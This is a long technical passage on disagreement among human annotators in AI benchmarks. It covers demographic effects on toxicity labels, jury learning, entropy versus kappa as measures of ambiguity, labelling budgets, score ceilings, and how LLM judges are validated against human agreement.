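Orlikowski and colleagues tested how much knowing annotators' demographics helps to predict their individual labels. They used about 112,000 toxicity labels from 5,002 Americans and trained a model with a separate component for each annotator. They then added components for gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they also trained models with people shuffled between groups. For women, the F-scores were 62.2 without group information, 62.3 with it and 62.4 with shuffled groups. The differences were not significant for any group.

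The model already had about 20 labels from each annotator, so the experiment tested only whether demographics add information beyond those labels. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) used the same collection of labels and also tested a model that was given annotators' groups but not their identities. They measured average error on a scale from 0 to 4.

| What the model used | Average error |
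|---|---|
| The comment only | 0.90 |
| The comment and the annotator's groups | 0.81 |
| The comment, the groups and the individual annotator | 0.61 |

Demographics helped a little when the model knew nothing else about a person. Knowing the individual helped about three times as much.

In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) looked for group effects in four datasets of harmful language, including D3CODE. Their statistical model gave every annotator and every item its own baseline. Without the annotator baselines, 20 women who happen to be harsh annotators, each labelling 50 comments, would produce 1,000 labels that look like strong evidence that women in general label harshly.

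With those baselines in place, no annotator characteristic had a clear effect on its own in two of the datasets. For D3CODE, the researchers split the annotators into two halves, and only how much people valued protecting others from harm mattered on its own in both halves. In the fourth dataset, the consistent predictors were whether an annotator thought the comment being labeled was fine to see and whether it should be removed. Those questions are so close to asking whether the comment is toxic that they explain little.

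Combinations of annotator traits and text features mattered more. In one dataset, hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger ones'. In D3CODE, women seemed to give higher ratings to comments containing slurs about prostitution. Such effects can disappear when ratings are averaged over all comments but still determine the labels of particular comments. They are not very stable, however, since only about half of the effects that Maurer and colleagues found in D3CODE appeared in both halves when the annotators were split in two.

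The study's results make large, general differences between men and women, or between young and old, look unlikely in these datasets. They do not show that there are no demographic differences, because the method is designed to shrink small, uncertain effects towards zero and one of the datasets had only 262 annotators.

### Recruiting more than one of each

If people vary widely within groups, a panel with one annotator from each group looks diverse, but we learn little about either group from it. In the opening example, a random member of A and a random member of B give the same label 38% of the time, and 6% of the time the member of A chooses "not offensive" while the member of B chooses "offensive".

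Developers who want to compare groups can recruit equal numbers from each and then weight the results to match the readership. Suppose that group A makes up 20% of readers and group B the rest, that 80% of A and 30% of B find a comment offensive, and that the budget allows 100 annotators. A simple random sample would include about 20 people from A and estimate the share of A who find the comment offensive with a standard error of 9 percentage points. Recruiting 50 from each group reduces that error to under 6 points. It raises the standard error of the weighted estimate for all readers only slightly, from 4.9 points to 5.3. The developers have to apply the weights, because an unweighted vote of the 100 annotators would tend to label the comment offensive when most readers disagree.

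They should also assign each group's members to items at random. Maurer and colleagues found an apparent effect of being Hindu, but concluded that it arose because more Hindu annotators had happened to receive posts full of slang and misspellings.

Maurer and colleagues suggest assigning more annotators to items that groups are likely to label differently, for example by having many women of different backgrounds label posts with slurs against women. That seems a better use of money than applying the same demographic quota to every comment, although developers can only target the differences they already suspect.

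### Jury learning

Recruitment can reveal that 80% of A and 30% of B object to a comment. It cannot determine how much each group should count. Gordon and colleagues developed jury learning to make developers choose explicitly, and demonstrated it on toxicity labels from 17,280 people. It works as follows:

1. Developers start with a dataset that keeps each annotator's labels and records characteristics such as gender, race and politics.
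2. They train a model to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment, using the text, the annotator's groups and that person's earlier labels.
3. They specify a jury, for example 12 seats with six for women and six for men.
4. The system fills the seats with random annotators who fit the description, predicts their ratings and averages them.
5. It repeats the draw, 100 times in the study's tests, and reports the median jury's verdict along with how much the juries varied.

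A jury with six members from A and six from B would cast an average of 6.6 votes for "offensive". With two from A and ten from B, the average would be 4.6. The system can also search for the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a verdict, or adjust the jury to the topic, for example by adding women when a comment is about women.

Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online communities to design juries, and analysed 16 of them. These juries gave non-White people 2.9 times the representation they had in the original dataset. The juries' verdicts differed from a standard classifier's on about 14% of comments, mostly ones on which annotators had disagreed more than usual. It is unclear how much of this difference came from the juries' composition, because the jury system also used a different, more accurate model. Running the jury system with the dataset's original mix of people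 would have separated the two effects.

The jurors are also simulated. They do not deliberate, and nobody asks the real annotators whether they accept the votes predicted for them. A benchmark developer who has enough real labels from each group can weight those labels by group instead of predicting votes.

### Who should count for more?

Weighting groups by their share of the population counts every reader equally. This suits a question such as "would most of our readers find this offensive?", because the weighted share of "yes" labels estimates the answer. But it also lets people with little at stake outvote those whom a comment attacks. If a group makes up 5% of readers, it can move the total by at most five percentage points, even if the comment is about its members and they all object. Davani and colleagues similarly warn that defining harm by a culture's values can conflict with fairness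 to marginalized people within that culture.

Another option is to give more weight to the people affected. They bear the harm, and they may understand an insult that others miss. Ten of the 16 moderators gave priority to groups that the sample comments targeted. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) likewise recommends annotators with an "insider perspective" when the guidelines leave the definition of hate partly to them. But somebody has to decide who is affected and who speaks for them. The author of a comment also has a stake in whether a moderator deletes it. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) objects that comparing insiders with outsiders treats a community as though its members shared one view.

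One CREHate post complains that Malays have a "holier than thou" attitude. The Australian and British panels labelled it hate, but the Singaporean panel did not. Singaporeans presumably know the context better, which is a reason to prefer their label. But Malays are a minority in Singapore, so a national panel may include few of them. Being the target of a post is also a reason to trust an annotator's judgement, and Malay annotators might have labelled this one differently.

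Expertise may also explain why groups label differently. In 30% of the conversations in DICES, safety experts chose "unsafe" where the crowd's majority chose "safe", while the reverse happened in 4%. If the experts noticed dangers that ordinary raters missed, following the crowd would mean labelling dangerous conversations safe. However, these experts also wrote the raters' guidelines, so they know what the company's policy prohibits, but not necessarily what the public finds acceptable. An expert's label deserves extra weight on whether medical advice is dangerous, but much less on whether a joke is in bad taste.

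These arguments suit different questions, so a developer has to decide what the label is for before choosing the weights. If the opening comment attacks group A, which makes up a fifth of readers, weighting by population puts the share of "offensive" ratings at 40%, and the label is "not offensive". Giving A half the weight because its members are the targets raises the share to 55%, and the label becomes "offensive".

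Gordon and colleagues recommend that organizations disclose the composition of their juries. Benchmark developers could also publish each group's share and sample size alongside the gold label. Anyone could then see that this comment is labeled "offensive" only if group A has more than 40% of the weight, and could recalculate the label for a different readership.

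## Measuring how ambiguous a task is

Once developers have decided whose judgments a benchmark should represent, they can measure how divided those people are. A common measure is entropy, which is zero when everyone would give an item the same label and highest when the labels are evenly split. If p_k is the share of the annotator population that would choose label k, the item's ambiguity is

H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

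Entropy is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. An item whose labels split 70–30 has an entropy of 0.7 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.74 = 0.88 bits.

| Split | Entropy | Chance that two random annotators disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 1.00 bit | 50% |
| 70–30 | 0.88 bit | 42% |
| 95–5 | 0.29 bit | 9.5% |

A 70–30 split between two labels gives a clear majority, but its entropy is 0.88 bits, close to the 1 bit of an even split. Even when only 5% of annotators dissent, the entropy is 0.29 bits.

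A task's ambiguity is the average entropy of its items' labels. If annotators split 95–5 on 80 comments and 50–50 on another 20, the average is 0.8 × 0.29 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.43 bits. A task on which they split about 91–9 on every comment would have nearly the same average, although none of its comments would be especially contentious. Developers should therefore publish the spread of the items' entropies as well as the average.

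Entropy also ignores the order of the labels. On a five-point scale of offensiveness, an even split between 1 and 2 has the same entropy as an even split between 1 and 5. The variance of the ratings is more informative on such scales.

### Why kappa doesn't measure ambiguity

Developers more often report kappa, which can be very low on a task where people hardly ever disagree. Suppose two annotators answer a yes-or-no question about 100 items. They both answer no on 98 of them, and each annotator alone answers yes on one of the other two. They agree on 98% of the items, but Cohen's kappa is slightly below zero, because two annotators who each answer no 99% of the time would be expected to agree on about 98% of items by chance.

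| | B: yes | B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: yes** | 90 | 5 | 95 |
| **A: no** | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| **Total** | 95 | 5 | 100 |

Suppose two annotators label 100 items, agree on 90 of them, and each say "yes" 95% of the time. Chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, as in Carletta's example, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ −0.05, slightly worse than chance. If they had agreed on 45 "yes" items and 45 "no" items instead, with the same ten disagreements, kappa would have been 0.80.

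This sensitivity to how common each label is, or its prevalence, is known as the kappa paradox. It is less paradoxical once we see what kappa measures. Suppose the annotators come at random from one population, a share p_i of which would answer "yes" to item i, and the average of these shares is p̄. With many items, kappa then comes to

κ ≈ variance of p_i / (p̄(1 − p̄))

So kappa depends on how much the items differ from one another. In the example above, the annotators never agreed on a single "no", so their labels give no evidence that any item differs from the rest. A kappa near zero is a reasonable description of that, but it says little about how ambiguous the items are. The formula gives these values for three invented tasks:

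| Task | Average entropy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of people say "yes" to every item | 0.29 bit | 0 |
| 95% say "yes" to half the items and 95% say "no" to the rest | 0.29 bit | 0.81 |
| People split 50–50 on every item | 1.00 bit | 0 |

The first two tasks are equally ambiguous but have very different kappas, while the first and third have the same kappa but very different ambiguity.

James describes Gwet's AC1, an agreement coefficient that estimates chance agreement differently from kappa, as more stable when one label dominates. For the 100 items above, AC1 is 0.89. Researchers with very lopsided labels sometimes report it beside kappa, which seems sensible, but it still measures agreement between annotators, not how divided a population is on each item.

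### High agreement doesn't guarantee a clean benchmark

Even when both labels are common, a high kappa can hide many unreliable gold labels. *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2009) showed this with a simple model in which every item is either easy or hard. All annotators give an easy item the same label, but each labels a hard item as if by tossing a coin. The coin toss is a simplification, but annotators in an earlier project on metaphor retracted some of their own labels when they revisited their work after four to eight weeks.

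Suppose two annotators label 1,000 items, use each of two labels equally often and agree on 900. Their kappa is 0.8, which most developers would accept. If the annotators guess at random on hard items, they will agree on about half of them, so the 100 disagreements imply about 100 more hard items on which they agreed by chance. These make up about 11% of the 900 agreed labels. Allowing for random variation, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman put the figure at up to 13.8% with 95% confidence. To be equally confident that it is no more than 5%, developers could accept at most 33 disagreements, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.93.

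With more annotators, a dataset can have cleaner labels but a lower kappa. Suppose five people sort 1,000 items into two categories and all agree on 660 of them. Kappa would be about 0.64, below the usual threshold of 0.67, and many developers would discard the dataset. But five people guessing at random would all agree only one time in 16, so chance explains about 23 of the 660 unanimous labels, or 3.5%.

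If 125 of a benchmark's 900 gold labels are coin tosses, two models that are equally good on the easy items can still get different scores by chance. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman's cautious bound on this difference is 35 answers, or 3.9 percentage points, while a standard approximation gives about 16 answers, or 1.8 points. A one-point lead on such a benchmark would mean very little, so they recommend publishing an estimate of the noise along with the data.

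They also recommend testing models only on items where the annotators agreed, which has the drawbacks of deleting disputed items. Their model can't represent an item that splits 70–30. With 800 easy items and 200 hard ones, the average entropy is 0.20 bit. The second task in the previous table has almost the same agreement and kappa, but its average entropy is 0.29 bit. We can't tell from agreement or kappa which of these describes a real dataset.

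### Why a few annotators make items look clear

Nobody knows the true label distribution, so developers usually put the observed vote shares into the entropy formula. Researchers call this the plug-in estimate, and it is too low on average. Suppose that a population is evenly divided on an item, so that its true entropy is 1 bit, and three random people label it. They all agree a quarter of the time, which gives a measured entropy of 0. Otherwise they split 2–1, which gives 0.92 bit. The average is

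0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 0.92 = 0.69 bit

When the population is evenly divided, any sampling error makes the item look less ambiguous than it is. With other splits, errors can go either way, but an error towards agreement lowers the entropy more than an equal error away from it raises it.

| True split | True entropy | Average with 3 annotators | With 5 | With 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
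| 70–30 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 95–5 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

Labelling more items makes the estimate more precise but doesn't reduce its bias. The bias also makes comparisons between datasets misleading, because a task with three annotators per item will look clearer than an equally ambiguous task with ten.

The oldest remedy is a correction that George Miller published in 1955. If there are m possible labels and an item has K annotations, it adds

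(m − 1) / (2K ln 2) bits

For two labels and three annotators, the correction is 1 / (2 × 3 × 0.693) = 0.24 bit, which raises the average for the 50–50 item from 0.69 to 0.93. The correction works less well for individual items because it adds the same amount whatever the votes were. A unanimous item gets 0.24 bit even if the whole population agrees on it, and an item with a 2–1 vote gets 1.16 bits, which is above the 1-bit maximum for two labels.

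The shortfall grows with the number of plausible labels, since three annotators, for example, cannot reveal a five-way split. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) puts it at around 1 bit when three annotators choose among five to ten plausible emotions.

The bias can also change research results. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (Arora, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) repeated a study of whether the grammatical gender of inanimate nouns is related to the adjectives used with them. Replacing the plug-in estimate with a better one nearly halved the measured relationship in Spanish, from 20.5% to 10.5% of its possible maximum. The relationship remained statistically significant in five of the seven languages. Word distributions have thousands of possible outcomes, so the best estimator for them may not be the best for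 a toxicity label.

### Learning from the other items

Another approach, called a Dirichlet prior, adds imaginary votes before counting the real ones. This keeps a 3–0 vote from implying that the whole population agrees, but the result depends heavily on how many imaginary votes we add. With one imaginary vote for each of two labels, the expected entropy after a 3–0 vote is 0.60 bit. With a tenth of a vote for each, it is 0.12 bit.

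The NSB (Nemenman-Shafee-Bialek) estimator averages the results over many possible numbers of imaginary votes instead of choosing one. It weights them so that every level of entropy is about equally plausible before any real votes are counted. Arora and colleagues found that NSB was among the best of the methods they compared once they had a reasonable amount of data. But when developers apply it to each item separately, information from the other items isn't used, and with only three votes the estimate can depend heavily on the starting assumptions.

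Fitting a shared Dirichlet prior to the whole dataset gives a starting assumption about each item. A unanimous vote probably means that people agree if nearly all items have unanimous votes, but it is more likely to be luck if most items have split votes. A simplified version has only two kinds of item, those on which people split 95–5 and those on which they split 50–50.

| | Mostly clear dataset | Mostly divided dataset |
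|---|---|---|
| Items that split 95–5 | 80% | 20% |
| Items that split 50–50 | 20% | 80% |
| Votes of three that are unanimous | 74% | 37% |
| Chance that an item with a unanimous vote splits 50–50 | 7% | 54% |
| Expected entropy of an item with a unanimous vote | 0.34 bit | 0.67 bit |

Developers would not know the values in the first two rows, but they can observe the third and use it to estimate them. The same 3–0 vote is then weaker evidence of agreement in the second dataset.

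Working back requires an assumption about what kinds of items exist. A task on which every item split 90–10, in one direction or the other, would also produce unanimous votes about 73% of the time. Three labels per item aren't enough to reliably tell it apart from the mostly clear dataset. Inoshita therefore uses a more flexible prior that allows for several kinds of item, and treats the plug-in estimate as a lower limit and the NSB estimate as an upper limit.

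Those limits can be far apart because no statistical method can fully make up for missing labels. Inoshita applied the methods to GoEmotions, a dataset of online comments with about 3.4 annotators per comment, after merging its emotions into seven groups. The estimated lowest error rate that any model could reach, which depends on the same label distributions, was 26% with the plug-in method and 39% with NSB.

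Finding out which items are ambiguous takes more labels still. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) drew small samples from the 100 labels for each ChaosNLI item. The entropy of three labels correlated at only 0.44 with the entropy of all 100, compared with 0.74 for ten labels and 0.85 for 20. The correlations would probably be higher in an ordinary dataset, because ChaosNLI's inference items had already divided annotators, and items that are all fairly ambiguous are harder to rank.

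Kohli also trained models on the samples. Training on all 100 labels per item, rather than on majority labels, brought the models closer to the human label distributions and made them better at identifying which items people disagreed about. Three labels per item provided 81% of the first improvement but only 51% of the second. Kohli's explanation is that a few labels give a fair estimate of the most popular label's share, whereas entropy also depends on the shares of the less popular ones.

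### More items or more labels per item?

Developers who can afford a fixed number of labels have to choose how many items to label (N) and how many labels to collect for each (K). Suppose they can afford 1,000 labels for a yes-or-no question, half of all answers are "yes", and the share of people who answer "yes" has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across items.

| Design | Standard error for the overall share of "yes" | Standard error for one evenly divided item |
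|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items, 1 label each | 1.6 points | 50 points |
| 100 items, 10 labels each | 3.3 points | 16 points |
| 10 items, 100 labels each | 9.6 points | 5 points |

Labeling more items improves the estimate of the overall share, because a label on a new comment adds more information about comments in general than a second label on the same one. To estimate how people divide on a particular item, it helps to collect more labels for that item. A developer who wants to measure ambiguity needs at least two labels on some items, since a single label can't reveal disagreement.

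The same distinction explains why studies of benchmark design seem to contradict each other. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, asked how to find the more accurate of two models that answer yes-or-no questions. They assumed that each item has a correct label, which they defined as the majority view of the whole crowd. They proved that with a large enough budget, collecting one label per item is best.

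For example, suppose each annotator gives the correct label 70% of the time. A majority of three is right 78% of the time, which makes the better model's expected lead 1.42 times as large. But collecting three labels per item leaves a third as many items, which makes the random error in the lead about √3 = 1.73 times as large, so the comparison becomes less reliable. Dorner and Hardt also checked more than four billion combinations of settings with smaller budgets and found no exception. Their theorem can fail if label errors systematically favour the worse model, or if the items themselves are expensive to obtain.

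Two other studies favour labelling more items over collecting more labels per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, a 2024 paper on ranking systems by human ratings, found that rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) simulated ways to spend a budget on emotion labels to predict how panels of annotators will vote across a whole dataset. In all 15 comparisons, spreading the labels evenly over all items did better than concentrating them on fewer items, and the difference was significant in 14. The second extra label on an item improved predictions less than half as much as the first.

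### The case for 100 labels per item

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, reached a very different conclusion. They looked for the smallest number of human labels needed to show that one model is better than another at a significance level of 0.05. At that level, a difference as large as the measured one would arise less than 5% of the time if the models were equally good.

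No existing dataset has enough labels to test this directly, so they simulated the responses. They fitted statistical distributions to the ratings in seven datasets and generated as many human responses as they needed. The better model's responses came from the same distributions as the humans'. For the worse model, they shifted each item's average by a small random amount. The table gives their results for a medium-sized shift, with models scored by the average distance between their mean response to an item and the humans' mean response. The last column is the second column divided by the third.

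| Dataset | Human labels needed | Labels per item | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Toxicity | 2,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Amazon product reviews | 4,000 | 100 | 40 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 4,000 | 10 | 400 |
| ConvAbuse (abuse of chatbots) | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| MultiDomain Agreement (offensive tweets) | 20,000 | 100 | 200 |
| ArMIS (misogyny in Arabic tweets) | 20,000 | 100 | 200 |
| HS-Brexit (hate speech) | 100,000 | 100 | 1,000 |

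The large numbers of labels per item make sense for this score because it compares averages, and a small shift in an item's average can't be detected if the human average comes from only five people. Homan and colleagues say that having more items matters more when the score only counts which model came closer on each item. Their results only partly support this. With a medium shift, 100 labels per item was still best for that score on six of the seven datasets. With a larger shift, the best number was between 1 and 50.

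I doubt that developers can apply these figures directly. In the simulation, each model also gave K responses per item, so some of the benefit of a larger K comes from averaging out the models' own randomness, which requires no extra annotators. The weaker model in the simulation was slightly wrong on nearly every item, but a real model might handle insults well and fail on sarcasm, and a benchmark of 20 comments could easily contain no sarcasm.

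The second problem is clearer in *Forest vs Tree*, a follow-up on categorical labels. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated two models on five sets of labels and again looked for the smallest sufficient budget. When they scored accuracy against majority labels, one or two labels per item were best on four of the five sets. When they compared whole label distributions, the best number was between 40 and 240 per item, with a total of 1,000 labels or fewer. In one case, the best design had 250 labels in total and 240 per item, which leaves room for only one item. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, present this framework as a roadmap for developers, but a design with one item is unsuitable for a benchmark.

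The simulations behind these two papers also treated every label as coming from a new person. In practice, one harsh annotator may label hundreds of items, and those labels all err in the same direction. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tracked who gave each label in three datasets. On the Stanford Toxicity data, where the same people label a batch of 20 comments, accounting for who gave each label raised the number of labels needed to compare models' accuracy from 500 to 2,500. When models were compared by the average difference between label distributions, the number needed rose from 500 to 1,000, and the best number of labels per item rose from 9 to 20. Developers who budget as though labels were independent will therefore tend to collect too few.

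The studies suggest that developers should choose the score before deciding how many labels to collect per item. When items have correct labels, one label on each of many items is usually best for ranking models by accuracy. Developers who want to compare models with label distributions, or identify ambiguous items, need ten or more labels per item and often several times that.

A mixed design can serve both purposes. With 5,000 labels, developers could collect three on each of 1,000 items and 20 more on each of 100 of them, chosen at random. The larger set would cover the variety of the task, while the smaller one would show how much ambiguity three labels miss and provide better evidence for a shared prior about what kinds of items exist. The random choice matters because extra labels on disputed items alone, as in most of ChaosNLI, can't show how ambiguous the whole task is.

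### What the figure depends on

An estimate of ambiguity applies only under the conditions in which the developers collected the labels. Inoshita defines each label distribution relative to an annotator population, a set of guidelines, the context that annotators see and the available labels. Changing any of these can change the distribution's entropy, even if the item's text stays the same.

Mixing two groups of annotators can make an item more ambiguous than it is for either group. If 80% of group A and 30% of group B call a comment offensive, the entropy of the labels is 0.72 bits within A, 0.88 bits within B, and 0.99 bits for an equal mix of the two.

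Detailed guidelines can greatly lower the entropy of the labels, as Röttger and colleagues' experiment suggests. Extra context can lower it by clarifying what a message means, or raise it, as it did for Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's annotators. Slips and careless answers also add entropy, and separating them from genuine variation requires further assumptions.

The choice of labels can change how ambiguous a task appears, even if people's judgments stay the same. Suppose that 62% of people say one sentence follows from another, 25% say it might or might not be true, and 13% say it contradicts the first. The entropy is 1.31 bits. If the developers merge the last two labels into "does not follow", the split becomes 62–38 and the entropy falls to 0.96 bit. Researchers sometimes divide entropy by its highest possible value to compare tasks with different numbers of labels. By that measure, merging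 the labels would make the judgments look more ambiguous, because the entropy would rise from 83% of the maximum to 96%.

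## The best score any model could reach

Suppose 70% of a newspaper's readers would call a comment toxic and 30% would not. Some readers will disagree with whichever label a model gives the comment. The ceiling is the highest expected score that any model could reach under a given scoring rule and annotator population. Most benchmarks use one of three scoring rules, and the same comment has a different ceiling under each.

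### Three scoring rules

The simplest rule compares the model's label with the label of one random member of the population. "Toxic" matches 70% of the time and "not toxic" 30%. No mix of the two answers scores higher than always answering "toxic". For example, a model that answered "toxic" at random 70% of the time would match only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time.

The same reasoning works for any item. Let p_i(k) be the share of the population that would give item i the label k, and suppose the model gives that label with probability q_i(k). Its chance of a match is Σ q_i(k) p_i(k). This is a weighted average of the shares, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The best strategy is always to give the most popular label, and the ceiling over N items is

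C = (1/N) Σ_i max_k p_i(k)

The best possible accuracy, C, is the share of readers who chose the most popular label, averaged over all items. The irreducible error is 1 − C. If readers split 90–10 on 80 comments and 60–40 on another 20, C is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 84%, and the irreducible error is 16%.

Most benchmarks instead compare the model with the majority vote of a small panel. "Toxic" is still the best answer for the 70–30 comment, but the ceiling is now the chance that most of the panel chooses "toxic", which is 84% for a panel of five and 98% for a panel of 25. For a 50–50 comment, the ceiling stays at 50% regardless of the panel's size.

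The third rule asks the model to estimate the label distribution. A model that reports "70% would say toxic" gets a perfect score if the developers know the true share, even though readers disagree. In practice the developers have only a panel's votes. If they score the squared gap between the model's figure and the panel's, the lowest gap that a model can expect is p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true share and n the size of the panel. With five annotators that is 0.21/5 = 0.042, or a typical miss of about 20 percentage points. (If the score is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a random annotator's label, the entropy of the labels sets the limit.)

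| Scoring rule | 70–30 comment | 50–50 comment | The 100 comments above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match one random annotator | 70% | 50% | 84% |
| Match the majority of five | 84% | 50% | 93% |
| Match the majority of 25 | 98% | 50% | 97% |
| Squared gap from five annotators' votes (lower is better) | 0.042 | 0.050 | 0.024 |

A score of 84% on the 100 comments could therefore be the best any model could reach or nine points below it, depending on how the developers made the gold labels.

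These ceilings are expected scores, so a model can exceed them by chance. On 1,000 comments like those in the last column, chance would typically move the best model's score under the random-annotator rule by about one point. The ceilings also assume that the model is given only the item. Take the earlier comment that 80% of group A and 30% of group B find offensive. If annotators are drawn at random from an equal mix of the two groups, a model can match them at most 55% of the time. A model that is also given the annotator's group can answer "offensive" for A and "not offensive" for B, and will match 75% of the time.

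### Why agreement between two people is not the ceiling

A model can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other, so agreement between annotators is not the ceiling that researchers often take it to be. On the 70–30 comment, two random readers agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a model that always answers "toxic" agrees with a random reader 70% of the time, because it always gives the majority label.

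On any item, the chance that two random people agree is Σ p_k², where p_k is the share of people who choose label k. Each p_k is at most the largest share, m, so this sum is at most m Σ p_k = m. Averaging over items gives A ≤ C, where A is the average pairwise agreement and C is the ceiling, so human agreement is the lowest value the ceiling could have.

For yes/no questions we can also find the highest value. If the more popular answer has share m, two people agree with probability a = m² + (1 − m)². Solving for m gives

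m = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

This curve flattens as a rises, so for a given average agreement, the average of m is largest when every item has the same split. Hence

A ≤ C ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

| Average agreement between two people | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 72% |
| 70% | 70% | 82% |
| 80% | 80% | 89% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

With 80% agreement, the ceiling ranges from 80%, if people are unanimous on 60% of the items and evenly divided on the rest, to about 89%, if they split 89–11 on every item.

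The bounds apply to the random-annotator rule and to raw agreement, not kappa. They assume the two annotators are drawn independently and at random from the population the score refers to. Annotators who conferred, or who came from one like-minded group, would agree more often than independently drawn ones and make the ceiling look too high. The bounds also treat A as known, but developers have to estimate it from a sample. With more than two labels, the lower bound still holds, and √A is a slightly looser upper bound because m² can't exceed Σ p_k².

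### Models that beat the annotators

The belief that agreement between annotators caps model performance seems never to have had a source. Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, searched for one and had a professional literature service search too. They quote six papers that state the belief, some by leading researchers, but they found no paper that cited any support for it.

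They also found 20 systems, described in six papers, that had scored higher than the annotators' agreement. The tasks included recognizing medical terms in clinical notes and detecting lies in court testimony. The median score of these systems was 0.84, compared with a median agreement of 0.75. Because they were looking for systems that beat the annotators, their results can't show how common such systems are.

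Some of those wins may also come from comparing different measures, because researchers usually report an F-score for the system but kappa for the annotators. The two annotators in the first kappa example had a kappa of 0.48. If we treat one as a model and the other as the answer key, the "model" has an F-score of 0.57 and appears to beat human agreement by nine points, although both figures describe the same labels. Boguslav and Cohen defend the comparison for tasks such as marking names in a text, where chance agreement is close to zero and the two measures coincide. That defence doesn't apply to a yes/no task like lie detection.

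Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, avoided this problem by simulating annotators and using the same measure for both comparisons. In their simplest simulation, each item had a value x drawn from a bell curve, and each of two annotators said "yes" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The annotators each labelled half of the 1,000 training items, and a simple model learned from the combined labels. Both annotators then labelled 100 new items. Over 100 runs, the model's average F-score against the annotators was 0.67, while the annotators' F-score against each other was 0.58.

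The ceiling formula predicts this result. Under these settings, two annotators should agree on about 59% of items, and the most popular label should have an average share of about 67.5%. Since "yes" and "no" are equally common, the F-scores should be close to those figures. The model had therefore roughly reached the ceiling by learning which answer was more likely and always giving it.

Richie and colleagues then varied how consistent the annotators were, how much their standards differed, whether the model always gave its best guess, and how much the annotators relied on information the model lacked. The model still beat the annotators' agreement in 46 of the 54 combinations. Differences between the annotators helped it, because it learned a compromise closer to each of them than they were to each other.

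In all eight combinations where the result reversed, the model lacked information that the annotators used. In seven, it also answered partly at random. In the eighth, it gave its best guess, but the annotators shared one standard and applied it very consistently, so the model had little noise to avoid. The researchers chose the amounts of missing information so that both outcomes would occur, so eight reversals in 54 combinations isn't an estimate of how often the result would reverse for real models.

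### AI judges and "human agreement"

Developers now often use language models as judges to grade other models' answers when there is no answer key. They commonly validate a judge by showing that it agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. That level of agreement is a reasonable minimum, but it doesn't show that the judge is as good as it could be.

Suppose that people agree with each other on 80% of yes/no gradings, and that the judge also agrees with a random person 80% of the time. These two figures don't determine how close the judge is to the ceiling, because that also depends on how people's disagreement is spread across the answers. If people are unanimous on some answers and evenly divided on the others, the judge may be at the ceiling. If they split 89–11 on every answer, the judge is almost nine points below it, and must be giving about one answer in nine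 the grade that only 11% of people chose.

The human figure and the judge's figure may also come from different scoring rules. In *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems recognize and respond to physical risks, two experts graded 400 responses separately and then resolved their disagreements. The benchmark compares the model judges' grades with the resolved grades, but its human figure compares the experts' first grades with each other. The difference hardly matters in this case, because the experts' kappa was at least 0.97 on every part of the grading.

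If five people grade a contested answer on which the population splits 70–30, a judge that always gives the popular grade will match their majority 84% of the time, while two people will match each other 58% of the time. A fairer comparison is with a sixth person, who would match the panel's majority 63% of the time. This reduces the judge's lead from 26 points to 21.

In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a correlation of about 0.84 for a panel of five AI judges that graded emotional-support conversations. They call this "at or above the human inter-rater ceiling", since they put agreement between human raters at about 0.45. But the 0.84 measures consistency among the judges, and averaging five ratings makes any measure more reliable. By the standard formula for the reliability of an average, five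 people whose individual ratings correlate at 0.45 would reach (5 × 0.45) / (1 + 4 × 0.45) = 0.80.

Consistent judges can also share a bias. When Huang and colleagues compared their judges' grades with human ratings of real support conversations, the correlation was only about 0.40, and 0.15 by a measure that allows for tied ratings. They acknowledge that their checks don't replace a study in which people use the same grading scheme.

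### Certifying a model as superhuman

A model that agrees with people more than they agree with each other may also be right more often than they are. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) tries to prove this for particular models using only human labels. It assumes that every item has one true label, which nobody can observe, and then bounds human accuracy from above and the model's accuracy from below.

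The rate at which annotators agree can be used to set an upper limit on their average accuracy. Suppose the average annotator is right with probability h, and that one annotator being right doesn't make another less likely to be right. Two annotators are then both right at least h² of the time, and they agree whenever both are right. Average agreement, A, is therefore at least h², so h is at most √A. A more cautious version also counts each annotator as agreeing with themselves, which raises the limit when there are few annotators.

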